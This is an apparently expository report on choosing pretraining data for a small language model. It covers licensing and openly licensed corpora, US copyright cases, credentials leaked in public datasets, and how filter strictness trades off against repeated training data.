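Paid licences exist mainly for large sellers. The Atlantic, Reuters, Wiley and Reddit have all signed agreements with AI companies, as Kandpal and Raffel note, but most training text comes from people who have received nothing. Even a developer who wanted to pay them would struggle, because most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them. A small team, already short of staff, would also have to negotiate with each owner separately.

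For most pretraining data, the realistic options are a crawl (the builder's own or someone else's), openly licensed text, and synthetic text. Commissioned writing makes more sense in post-training, where a thousand good answers, bought for $15 each under a clear contract, may be enough.

### What openly licensed text can do

The Common Pile is the most thorough attempt so far to collect enough openly licensed English text to train a useful model. It contains 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including scientific papers, program code, patents, court decisions, British parliamentary debates, old books, wikis and question-and-answer forums. The team accepted a work only if its copyright had expired or never existed, or if its licence let anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. This rule allows works under Creative Commons licences that require only credit, or credit and the same licence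 on any adaptation, but excludes works whose licences forbid commercial use or adaptations.

The team spent much of its effort checking that the licences were genuine. People often repost a copyrighted work with an open licence that they had no right to give, which the team calls "license laundering". The team therefore dropped several large collections whose labels it didn't trust. For web pages, it searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for Creative Commons notices. A notice may apply only to a photograph on the page, so the team checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept those where everything was under such a licence. It also picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of their videos.

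The team acknowledges that some wrongly labelled works will have got through. An open licence also doesn't prove that the author had AI training in mind. Someone who released a textbook under one in 2012 agreed to reuse in any medium, but almost certainly wasn't thinking of chatbots. Many of these licences require users to credit the author. This is easy when sharing the dataset, but nobody has a reliable way to credit the right authors for a model's answer.

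The team first tested the text by training small, 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. The version filtered and mixed for training, called the Comma dataset, beat three earlier openly licensed corpora on every test. It also beat the Pile, which includes unlicensed text, on all but two tests. FineWeb was best on most tests, but Comma was ahead on MMLU and ARC's science questions.

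Comma did significantly worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test common sense. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Other researchers have found that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sport, which few people publish under an open licence.

The team then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Comma v0.1-1T on 1 trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on 2 trillion. It compared them with models of the same size and similar training budgets that were trained on unlicensed text.

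| | Comma v0.1-1T | Comma v0.1-2T |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Llama 1, MPT and three others | Llama 2, OLMo Twin and DeepSeek LLM |
| Overall | Ahead on more than half the tests | About level |
| Strongest on | Science questions, MMLU, code | MMLU, easy science questions, social reasoning, code |
| Main weakness | HellaSwag and PIQA | Up to 16 passes over some sources |

The second model reused the first one's data mixture, so some sources appeared up to 16 times in its training. The team says a better run of that length was probably possible. Repetition would be less of a problem for the example model, because the mixture aimed for at most six passes over any source in a trillion tokens, or about three or four in the example model's 550 billion.

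These results show that a builder could have matched Llama 1 or Llama 2 without unlicensed text. That is a low standard for 2026, because all but one of the comparison models date from 2023 or 2024. The exception, Qwen3 8B, was released in 2025 and did better on most of the tests. But Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this took about 40 times the compute of Comma v0.1-1T and would cost nearly $7 million at the example's prices, compared with $166,000 for Comma. The comparison therefore can't show how much of Qwen3's lead comes from its text and how much from its budget. Still, nobody has yet demonstrated a permission-first model at the level of recent ones.

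### Licensed and unlicensed text at equal scale

Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, made a cleaner comparison by changing only the data. They trained the same models in the same way on nine English datasets, three of them permissively licensed. Their largest models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Training each of these would cost about $12,000 at the example's prices. The table gives average accuracy on 11 tests and separate results for two of them.

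| Training data | All 11 tests | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | Other nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 57% | 26% | 21% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae | 56% | 39% | 49% | 59% |
| Comma | 50% | 27% | 21% | 56% |
| Common Corpus, English part | 47% | 25% | 19% | 53% |

Comma and Common Corpus scored lower than every filtered dataset with mixed or unspecified licences, at all four model sizes. Comma had beaten FineWeb on ARC's science questions in the earlier experiment, but here it lost clearly to FineWeb-Edu's educational pages. The comparison may be unfair to Comma, because none of the 11 tests involves program code, which makes up a large part of the dataset and was where the 7-billion-parameter models did best.

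MixtureVitae, the third licensed corpus, comes within a point of FineWeb-Edu. Almost all of its gain over the other two licensed corpora comes from MMLU and CommonsenseQA. The other three models score close to what guessing would give on these tests (25% and 20%, respectively), so they had learned next to nothing that the tests could detect. MixtureVitae includes a lot of mathematics, code, worked reasoning and instructions with answers, much of it synthetic, and Nezhurina and colleagues think such material helps a small model with these two tests in particular. On the other nine tests, MixtureVitae is closer to Comma than to FineWeb-Edu.

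Some of this advantage may disappear in a finished assistant, because supervised fine-tuning might give the FineWeb-Edu model the same improvement for a few hundred dollars. The team didn't post-train its models, so this is untested. A builder who cares about consent also has to ask where MixtureVitae's synthetic text came from, since the Common Pile's stricter rules would have excluded it.

Still, the nine-point spread among the three licensed corpora is larger than the gap between the best of them and FineWeb-Edu. A licence only determines who may copy a text, so it affects a model indirectly, by changing which kinds of text are available. Governments, scientists and programmers often release their work, while bloggers and sports writers rarely do. Quality then depends on what the builder does with the text. KL3M, one of the corpora that scored below Comma in the earlier experiment, excludes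 text under a common Creative Commons licence and consists almost entirely of government documents. It may be the safest of them legally, but it is also among the least varied.

Small pilot runs can be misleading when the datasets differ this much. MixtureVitae ranked eighth out of nine with models of 0.13 billion parameters, but fourth with models of 1.7 billion. A builder who compared the datasets only at the smallest size would have rejected the best licensed option.

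### US law in late 2026

Much of the litigation over training data is in the United States, where the main question is whether training counts as fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Purpose and market effect have mattered most in the AI cases, according to Ohio State University Libraries. Some other countries have exemptions for text and data mining, so a builder outside the United States needs local advice.

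The most expensive mistake so far has been using pirated copies. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully taken millions of books from pirate websites. The company settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026 (AP, 2026). It covers just over 482,000 books, or about $3,100 per book.

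Anthropic is paying in stages. The first payment, $2,203.56 a book, went out in the week of 23 November, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. The company must make its last deposit within 30 days after its stock market launch, according to Entangled Text (2026), in *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*. By default, the author and publisher of a traditionally published book split the money equally. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reports that some authors consider the sum small next to the threat they see from AI.

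At the settlement's $3,100 a book, the example's whole $90,000 would pay for only 29 books. For a 70,000-word novel, the settlement is about 20 times what Kandpal and Raffel's formula gives for writing it. But this is the price of ending a piracy claim, and a licence might cost far more or far less. The practical lesson is that a builder who downloads a collection of books needs to know how its compiler got them.

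Copying from a business to compete with it is also risky. The start-up ROSS Intelligence built a search engine for court decisions and trained it on about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from judges' opinions. Contractors had taken many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions in its Westlaw database. In September 2026 a federal appeals court held that this was not fair use, because ROSS used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters's and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), who wrote the court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, calls it an ordinary copyright case.

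Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The case counts against the belief that rights holders only pursue rich companies. It also involved very little text. The lower court had found infringement of 2,243 headnotes, and Westlaw's editors try to keep each one under 800 characters. That comes to about 450,000 tokens at most, fewer than in the 1,000 examples used for LIMA. A team that writes its own tuning data can therefore face legal trouble over a few thousand borrowed questions, even if its pretraining corpus has no copyright problems.

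The ruling doesn't decide the matter for chatbots. The judges stressed that ROSS's system, unlike a chatbot, wrote nothing new and only returned passages from existing opinions. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect the reasoning to be tested in other AI cases almost at once.

An ordinary web crawl falls somewhere between these cases. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, which was decided the same week as the first *Bartz* ruling. But according to the law professor Contreras (2026), the judge's view was that training is usually not fair use, and that Meta won because the authors' lawyers had argued their case poorly. A month earlier, the US Copyright Office had said that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

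*The New York Times v. OpenAI* may make the law clearer. The newspaper sued in December 2023, and its case now sits alongside others from news publishers who assert rights in 10.8 million works. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that at the start of November 2026 the judge had still not ruled on whether OpenAI's training was fair use. Any ruling could be appealed, so a builder who starts training now will probably finish before knowing the answer.

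### The case against requiring permission

Opponents of the permission-first view think that training is learning from published work, and that nobody needs a licence to learn. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warns that attacks on training endanger a core principle of free expression. An industry association argues in its brief in the *New York Times* case that developers copy works to analyse them, and that nobody reads or distributes the copies.

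The US government has taken the same side. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice starts from the country's interest in a competitive AI industry. The department asks the court to treat training on copyrighted writing as fair use and calls the market-harm reasoning in *Kadrey* deeply flawed, according to IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026). Such a brief is only advice that the judge doesn't have to follow, as Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) points out.

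Even if this side wins, a builder could still be liable for what the model writes. The law professor Sag notes that the government treats training separately from any infringing output. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither party. It argues that training was probably fair use, but that fair use probably does not cover a chatbot that fetches web pages and reproduces them in its answers. A model that reproduces long passages from its training data raises a similar problem. Removing duplicates from the data helps, because models tend to memorise text that is repeated many times.

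The other objection is that few developers could afford to pay. Kandpal and Raffel compared the estimated labour cost of ten organisations' datasets with their annual revenue. The cost was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them and more than all of it for three. They conclude that if developers had to pay for their data even at these low rates, only the richest could still train leading models, excluding university groups and start-ups. A rule meant to protect writers from large technology companies could therefore leave those companies with less competition.

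This is a strong argument against making payment compulsory. It is a much weaker argument against choosing openly licensed text, which is free and no easier for rich companies to get. The drawback is lower quality. Comma was 7 points behind FineWeb-Edu in the equal-scale comparison, and 5 behind the crudely filtered C4, which Nezhurina and colleagues also tested. Fewer legal worries may be worth that loss to a public body that has to justify its sources, or a company whose customers ask about them. A research group that plans to publish one paper about a small model may reasonably decide otherwise.

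### Passwords in public datasets

Free corpora also contain private information that people published by accident, a problem that copyright arguments tend to overlook. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, June 2026) describes Truffle Security's search of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such data. The company found 221,303 different passwords, keys and other credentials that still worked, spread over 6,003 datasets.

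Some of the leaked credentials would let a stranger do serious damage, including 8,594 working logins to databases and 223 GitHub tokens that allow changes to other people's software. One gave access to personal data on what Truffle Security estimates to be 3.7% of the world's population. But many of the finds are trivial. The typical exposed database of one common type held less than 3 megabytes, and the names suggest that many belonged to tutorials or hobby projects. Truffle Security sells tools for finding such leaks, so it has an interest in alarming people, but it did check that the credentials worked.

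Someone pasted code containing a key to a Brazilian lender's cloud account into a chatbot. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats, and the leaked key then spread to about 18 copies of the collection.

A model trained on text that contains credentials may memorise a key and give it to a user who asks for example code. If the builder publishes the corpus, as the permission-first view encourages, anyone can search it for keys directly. Open licences don't prevent this, because a programmer can openly license a project that has a password in it. An author's permission also doesn't cover other people whose addresses appear on the page. The Common Pile's filters replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders in its ordinary text, but those three patterns wouldn't catch a cloud key. A builder therefore needs to run a separate scan for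 credentials before training, when a key is still easy to remove, above all on code and chat logs.

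## How strict a filter should be at a given budget

A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it. This is hardly a problem for a builder with a small budget who works in English, because the best tenth of a large pool is still more text than they can train on. A builder who works in German or Swahili, or who accepts only openly licensed text, runs out of good text much sooner and must either repeat the best pages or include worse ones.

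The right threshold therefore depends on the size of the pool and how much training the builder can pay for. It also depends on the size of the model, since large models seem to learn more from mediocre text than small ones do. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) accordingly distinguishes compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training. The example model is compute-bound in English, but the same plan would be data-bound in a language with only 10 billion tokens of web text.

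### What a repeated token is worth

Early language models were usually trained on each page once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues tested what happens when the text runs out and training continues on the same pages. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found repeated text nearly as good as fresh text for up to about four epochs, still helpful until about the sixteenth, and of no further benefit after the fortieth.

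The usual scaling laws can't predict this because they assume that a model sees every token exactly once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore replaced the number of tokens with an effective number, in which each repeat counts for less than the one before. If a model reads D unique tokens r times:

effective tokens = D × (1 + R × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R)))

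R is a constant that controls how quickly repeats lose value. When r is small, the formula gives roughly r × D, so each pass counts almost in full. As r grows, the total levels off at (1 + R) × D. Setting R to 15 roughly reproduces the pattern above. In this table, one pass over fresh text is worth 1.

| Passes | Value of the last pass | Value of all passes | Average value per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
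| 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 10 | 0.57 | 7.8 | 78% |
| 16 | 0.38 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 0.08 | 14.9 | 37% |

Suppose a strict filter leaves 55 billion tokens, which the example model would have to read ten times, while a loose filter leaves enough for a single pass. The ten passes are worth 7.8 × 55 billion, or about 430 billion fresh, strictly filtered tokens. The strict filter is therefore better only if an average loosely filtered token is worth less than 78% of a fresh, strictly filtered one. If the strict filter left a quarter as much text, the model would read it 40 times, and the strict filter would be better only if that figure were below 37%.

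These numbers are illustrative. The real rate of decline depends on the model and the text. The formula also assumes that repeats never do harm, but a model trained on the same pages too many times starts to memorise them and gets worse at everything else.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) concluded that the choice of filter should depend on the compute budget. They studied models that match images with captions, and assumed that a sample's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repeats. From a pool of 128 million captioned images, a popular filter kept the best 10%. When the model trained on 128 million samples, seeing each filtered image ten times, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5%. After about 450 million samples, or 35 views of each filtered image, training on the unfiltered pool gave higher accuracy.

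The exact crossing point doesn't apply to text. Image-caption models learn by comparing samples with each other, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. The team warns that a pool ten times larger might delay the reversal considerably.

### A looser filter for a larger model

The best threshold loosens as the compute budget grows, even when no page repeats. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* ranked one pool, Nemotron-CC, by similarity to benchmark questions and compared models trained on the top 3%, the top 10%, the top 30% and the whole pool. The top 3% gave the highest accuracy at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the top 10% did at around 10²². The fitted curves predict that the top 30% will be best at 10²³, but the models used to fit them stopped at about 10²². The paper suggests that small models need selective data while larger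 ones can learn from noisier, more varied text.

The example's budget of 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs lies between the last two. On logarithmic scales, a straight line from 3% at 10²⁰ to 30% at 10²³ passes through about 18%. This is only an illustration, since the team tested four rates and "30%" just means that 30% beat the other three. The team's own fitted formula, with C for training compute, is

percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

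which gives 15.5% for the example. On a second pool, DCLM-RefinedWeb, the threshold loosened more slowly, and the corresponding formula gives 8%.

Both formulas also assume that the model grows with its training data. The most efficient balance in these experiments was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, but the example uses 80. When the team fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and trained it for longer, the best rate still rose from 3% to 10%, but it didn't reach 30% at any budget below 10²⁴ FLOPs. The formula for this fixed size gives 9% for 550 billion tokens.

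This makes sense if tolerance for poor text comes from having more parameters. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained for the most efficient length would use only about 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and the first formula also gives 9% for that budget. The builder in the example trains for much longer, but the extra training doesn't make the model any larger, so the filter should stay close to what suits the smaller budget.

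Keeping roughly the top tenth therefore looks sensible for the example. That leaves 2.4 trillion tokens of DCLM-RefinedWeb or 630 billion of Nemotron-CC, and either is enough for the plan without repeating data. A builder who picks 8% or 15% probably loses little, because neighbouring rates give almost the same accuracy near a crossing point. But all these rates come from one way of ranking pages and the ten benchmarks it targeted, and a filter built for broader aims might work best at a different rate.

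### Ten passes over a small corpus

When the best tenth of the pool is too small, the builder has to compare repeated good text with fresh mediocre text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison at close to the example's budget. It compared training for ten epochs on DCLM-Baseline with training for one epoch on RefinedWeb, the looser corpus from which DCLM-Baseline's classifier picks the best tenth. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, which takes 1.9 × 10²² FLOPs.

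The repeated, strictly filtered text did best at every budget tested, but only after the team raised the weight decay, a training setting that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step and so makes it harder for the model to memorise particular pages. The table gives CORE scores for the largest models on DCLM-Baseline, multiplied by 100.

| Passes over the text | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
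|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

Compared with a single pass at the usual weight decay, ten passes lower the score by 6.1 points if the builder leaves the weight decay unchanged and by 2.7 if the builder doubles it. The team recommends multiplying the weight decay by roughly the square root of the number of passes, which would mean tripling it for ten passes, although doubling did better here.

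Good text tolerated repetition no better than ordinary text. The strictly filtered corpus won because it gave better results before any repetition. It could also be repeated more times when models trained on more tokens per parameter, which favours the example, since Fang and colleagues' largest models trained on only 20. They warn, however, that if text is much scarcer than compute, a couple of passes over RefinedWeb will probably beat many passes over DCLM-Baseline.

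Most languages are closer to that situation than English is. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) studies German, which has hundreds of billions of tokens on the web but not many trillions. The team started with 496 million documents and built three classifiers, for coherent, informative and educational text. About 5% of the documents passed all three, leaving 28 billion tokens. The team then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

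| Training text | Passes | Average on six German tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent | 1 | 36.5 |
| Informative | 1.5 | 38.0 |
| Educational | 3.0 | 38.6 |
| All three | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Half random, then half all three | 1.3 | 37.6 |
| An outside filter, AA High | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The strictest filter's lead over random documents was 4.9 points at the smaller model size and 5.1 points at 1 billion parameters. At the smaller size, strictly filtered text was still ahead after training doubled to 200 billion tokens, even though the model made 7.2 passes over it and the random documents were all new. After supervised fine-tuning, the small model trained on strictly filtered text for 100 billion tokens answered 14.4% of test prompts correctly, compared with 9.1% for the one trained on random documents.

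The filter in the bottom row, AA High, kept even less text than the strictest German filter but did worse than no selection at all. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that labelled its pages. A builder should therefore check that a filter beats random text in a single pass before repeating the text it keeps. The study's largest run trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, so the results are weak evidence about models the size of the example.

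In practice, builders usually mix a scarce source, such as Swahili or mathematics, into plentiful web text and repeat only the scarce part. If a builder has 5 billion tokens of Swahili and wants Swahili to make up 10% of the example's 550 billion training tokens, the model trains on them 11 times. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models on such mixtures and found that the best number of repeats rose with the length of training, to as many as 15 or 20. Fresh text from the plentiful source keeps the model from memorising the scarce one.

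The models tested had at most 805 million parameters, and the best number of repeats fell as models grew, since larger ones memorise faster. The example should probably use far fewer than 20 repeats.

Sedova and colleagues also varied how strict a quality filter was while mixing its output with unfiltered text. The top 1% of their pool was only 26 million tokens. The top 5% did best in short runs, but the top 10% overtook it after about 5 billion tokens of training. By 30 billion, the loss was 2.33 for the top 10% and 2.80 for the top 1%. They measured loss on the same examples of good text used to train the filter, so the strictest setting did worse even on the kind of text the filter was meant to find.

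An experiment note from the open project Marin, *High Quality Many Epochs vs Lower quality fewer epoch*, supports the same conclusion. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 42 billion tokens did better with one pass over filtered web pages than with about 33 passes over a small collection from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

### When the unfiltered web wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) take the argument for looser filters to its limit in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They conclude that with unlimited compute, when the builder can train a model of any size for as long as it keeps improving, the unfiltered corpus gives the best model. The title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that simple methods that make better use of more compute tend eventually to outperform methods built on human insight.

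They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, the 240-trillion-token extract of Common Crawl, and applied five filters from the DCLM pipeline to it.

| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little internal repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
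| RefinedWeb, which combines these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million |

The team trained models from 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version for many lengths of time, tuning the weight decay for each. It measured their average loss on three other collections: C4, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu, and the synthetic text of Cosmopedia. The experiments took more than 20,000 hours in total on Nvidia H200 chips.

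Even after 100 billion tokens of training, a 15-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample looked unlikely ever to match one trained on filtered text, unless the filter was DCLM-Baseline. Models with 330 million parameters or more did worse on unfiltered text at first but eventually did better on it than on text from any of the five filters, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss in any run was 3.37, for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text.

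DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because it had only 14 million tokens, which is very little for any of these models. The team therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. The unfiltered sample still gave better results with enough training.

### Shuffled words and random letters

Mohri and colleagues tested how much junk text a model can tolerate by adding two kinds to its training data. One was strings of made-up words, drawn from a list of 10,000 random combinations of letters. The other was additional web pages with their words in random order.

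Both made small models worse, but the gap closed as the models grew. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with shuffled pages added than with the original sample alone. This was true for every amount of shuffled text the team tried except the largest, which was eight times the original text. Presumably a model can still learn from a shuffled page which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris".

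The team's explanation is that a large enough model can store what it learns from bad text separately from what it learns from good text. They prove a version of this for a very simple linear model that has to learn several tasks at once. Its rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can hold. If the patterns in the data have strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from strongest to weakest, the lowest possible error is

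noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

The sum covers the patterns that don't fit in the model. A model with room for every pattern loses nothing by learning useless ones too, but in a smaller model the tasks compete for space. The proof assumes that inputs from different tasks can be told apart perfectly. This may be roughly true of random letters, but it is less likely for a plausible page that is wrong.

False statements are the main exception the team allows for. A model trained often enough on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. To see how common false statements are, the team searched Common Crawl for documents related to MMLU questions and had a language model judge whether each supported or contradicted the right answer. For medical genetics, the team found an average of 2.8 supporting documents and 0.23 contradicting ones. For world religions, it found no contradicting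 documents.

According to a second piece of theory, filtering helps with facts only if the filter keeps a smaller share of the wrong statements than of the right ones. A filter that discards 99% of the pool can fail this condition on an obscure subject by removing every page that has the right answer.

### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Because the sample was tiny, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with larger ones, using only RefinedWeb as the filter. For a model of 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook filtered text after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion, so the total training required rose from under a billion tokens to 100 billion. With 80 million parameters and the largest pool, unfiltered text never overtook filtered text. As the pool grows, unfiltered text therefore needs a larger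 model as well as longer training to come out ahead.

The team used these crossing points to forecast how much compute it would take for the whole 240-trillion-token pool to beat its filtered version. One fit assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ FLOPs.

| | FLOPs | Share of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Example model | 2.3 × 10²² | 1 in 44 million |
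| Largest known runs, as Mohri and colleagues estimate them | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 in 2,000 |
| Largest run by 2030, in a forecast they cite | 10²⁹ | 1 in 10 |
| Unfiltered pool beats RefinedWeb | 10³⁰ | |

At the example's prices, the run in the last row would cost about $4 trillion. The estimate for the largest known runs is based on a model from 2025. Laboratories may have trained larger ones since, but even a run with ten times more compute would still be far below the threshold.

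The forecast is shaky. It assumes a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested, and more than a billion times the 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs that the 1-billion-parameter model needed on that pool. Some of the crossing points behind the forecast were also extrapolated from shorter runs. The agreement between the two fits is less reassuring than it seems, because they describe very different models. With 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOPs would train a model with 17 trillion parameters for about 42 passes over the pool. With four passes, the same compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

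Duplicates could push the threshold higher. A small random sample of the web contains few copies of the same page, but the full pool contains many, so the pool has less new text than its size suggests. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't expect it to change the general conclusion.

Their use of loss as the measure is easier to defend, because loss varies more smoothly than test scores and small models show little measurable ability on many tests. Two of the three collections consist of the kind of text that filters are meant to find, so the measure doesn't obviously favour the raw web. The team also ran three easy benchmarks, including ARC-Easy and PIQA, and saw roughly the same trends with much more noise. But even the best model in the filter comparison was poor, since a loss of 3.37 corresponds to about 29 equally likely options at each token. None of the models went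 through post-training, either. Research the team cites also found that quality classifiers can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on good text, so a filter might keep an advantage on tests after losing it on this measure.

The finding doesn't affect the English example, because the builder's budget only covers training on a tiny part of the pool. It matters much more when the pool is small. If a language had only 10 billion tokens of web text, the example's training run would go through them 55 times, well past the ten passes at which a much smaller model already did better without RefinedWeb's rules. The German experiments don't contradict this, because their shorter runs on random documents covered only about a quarter of the full German pool of nearly 400 billion tokens.

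Anyone with a pool that small should compare strict, loose and unfiltered versions in trial runs before discarding text. Even then, the analogy isn't exact, because Mohri and colleagues' unfiltered sample was mostly not in English, and a single-language pool has already been through one of their filters.

### Faster learning or a better model

If enough compute can make up for the lack of a filter, the filter mainly saved time. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether this was true of various methods for reweighting or selecting text, by checking whether their advantage over ordinary training lasted as training went on.

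They also turned the idea into a measurement that a builder can make before paying for any curation:

Δ = (target loss − training loss), minus the same difference for a reference model

The losses come from a model trained on uncurated text, and the builder takes the absolute value of the result. Subtracting the reference model's difference removes the effect of one text being harder to predict than the other. A Δ near zero suggests that the training text already resembles the target.

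The team trained 160-million-parameter models on text from seven sources and compared using equal shares of each source with five methods for choosing better shares. The table gives the final perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would leave the model equally uncertain, so lower is better.

| Target | Δ | Equal shares | Best of five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training text | 0.08 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
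| A source left out of training | 0.47 | 49.2 | 40.2 |
| Same sources, but so little text that the small ones repeat | 0.65 | 28.6 | 26.0 |

In the first row, one method led by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead then disappeared. A builder who had stopped during that lead would have thought the method produced a better model.

Selecting individual pages gave a similar result. The team continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, or on the 60% of them that each selection method ranked highest. When the target was more pages of the same kind, training on everything averaged 17.2% on eight tests, and the selection methods averaged between 14.3% and 17.5%. When the target was worked maths problems, two methods that used examples of the target reached 27.1% and 31.3%. Methods that did not use such examples brought no improvement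 in either case.

This seems to conflict with Mohri and colleagues' result. Educational text differs from the raw web, so Wang and colleagues' theory implies that a filter should be able to produce a lasting improvement on it, but the improvement didn't last once there was enough compute. Model size probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues derive their theory from a perceptron, a very simple model that has to compromise between conflicting sources, whereas a large language model may have room to learn each source separately. Their own tests are consistent with this explanation, since the gain from reweighting towards the missing source fell from 9.0 points at 160 million parameters to 5.3 at 1.1 billion.

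A small builder gains from acceleration either way, so the distinction mainly helps in deciding when to stop improving the filter. If Δ is near zero, a builder who already has a decent filter should spend the next thousand dollars on more training rather than on a better filter. If Δ is large, good examples of the intended use are probably worth more than either additional training or a better filter.

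### Weighting pages instead of discarding them

A filter treats the page just above the threshold as fully useful and the page just below it as worthless. A builder can instead keep both and include the better one more often. *InfoLaw* (2026) studies mixtures of this kind. It sorts documents into groups by the average score of two quality classifiers and never gives a worse group more weight than a better one. The number of passes over each group follows from its weight:

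passes = weight × total training tokens ÷ tokens in the group

If the best group in the example contains 20 billion tokens and gets a weight of 10%, the model trains on it 2.75 times. If a poor group of 500 billion tokens gets the same weight, the model trains on about a ninth of its pages, once each.

Fang and colleagues tested weighting individual pages, using models of 7 billion parameters trained on 138 billion tokens. They ranked pages by a classifier's score and by how many near-copies each had in the corpus, because pages that many sites reproduce were better than average. With 3.8 trillion tokens to choose from, taking the best pages once each gave a CORE score of 46.1, compared with 44.4 for random pages. Including the very best pages up to four times gave 46.0, so repetition did not help when there was plenty of good text. When they cut the pool to 280 billion tokens, about twice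 what the model needed, repeating the best pages in this way worked best.

In the German results, every schedule that gave part of the training to weaker text did worse than repeating the strict core, at least for up to seven passes. Weighting helps most when the good text is running out, and at small budgets it can dilute the corpus with weaker text.

Marin uses the largest public version of the method. As Held describes it, the pipeline collects 152 open datasets with 25.25 trillion tokens. Removing duplicates cuts 2.13 trillion tokens, and a search for leaked test questions cuts another 14 billion. The pipeline then sorts the rest into Marin's 200 groups by topic and quality, with separate quality thresholds for prose, code and mathematics because quality looks different in each. The regression fitted to about 1,000 small trial runs guides the weight of each group.

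Few small teams could pay for a thousand trial runs, but Marin has published the results of its own along with the code. A team that reuses them should allow for two biases. The regression optimizes for benchmarks, which has the drawbacks of any narrow target. Also, if small models do better with stricter filters, as the experiments on filter rates found, small trial runs will lead to more weight on the top quality bands than is best for a large model. This second bias matters less for a model of 6.9 billion parameters than for Marin's biggest ones.

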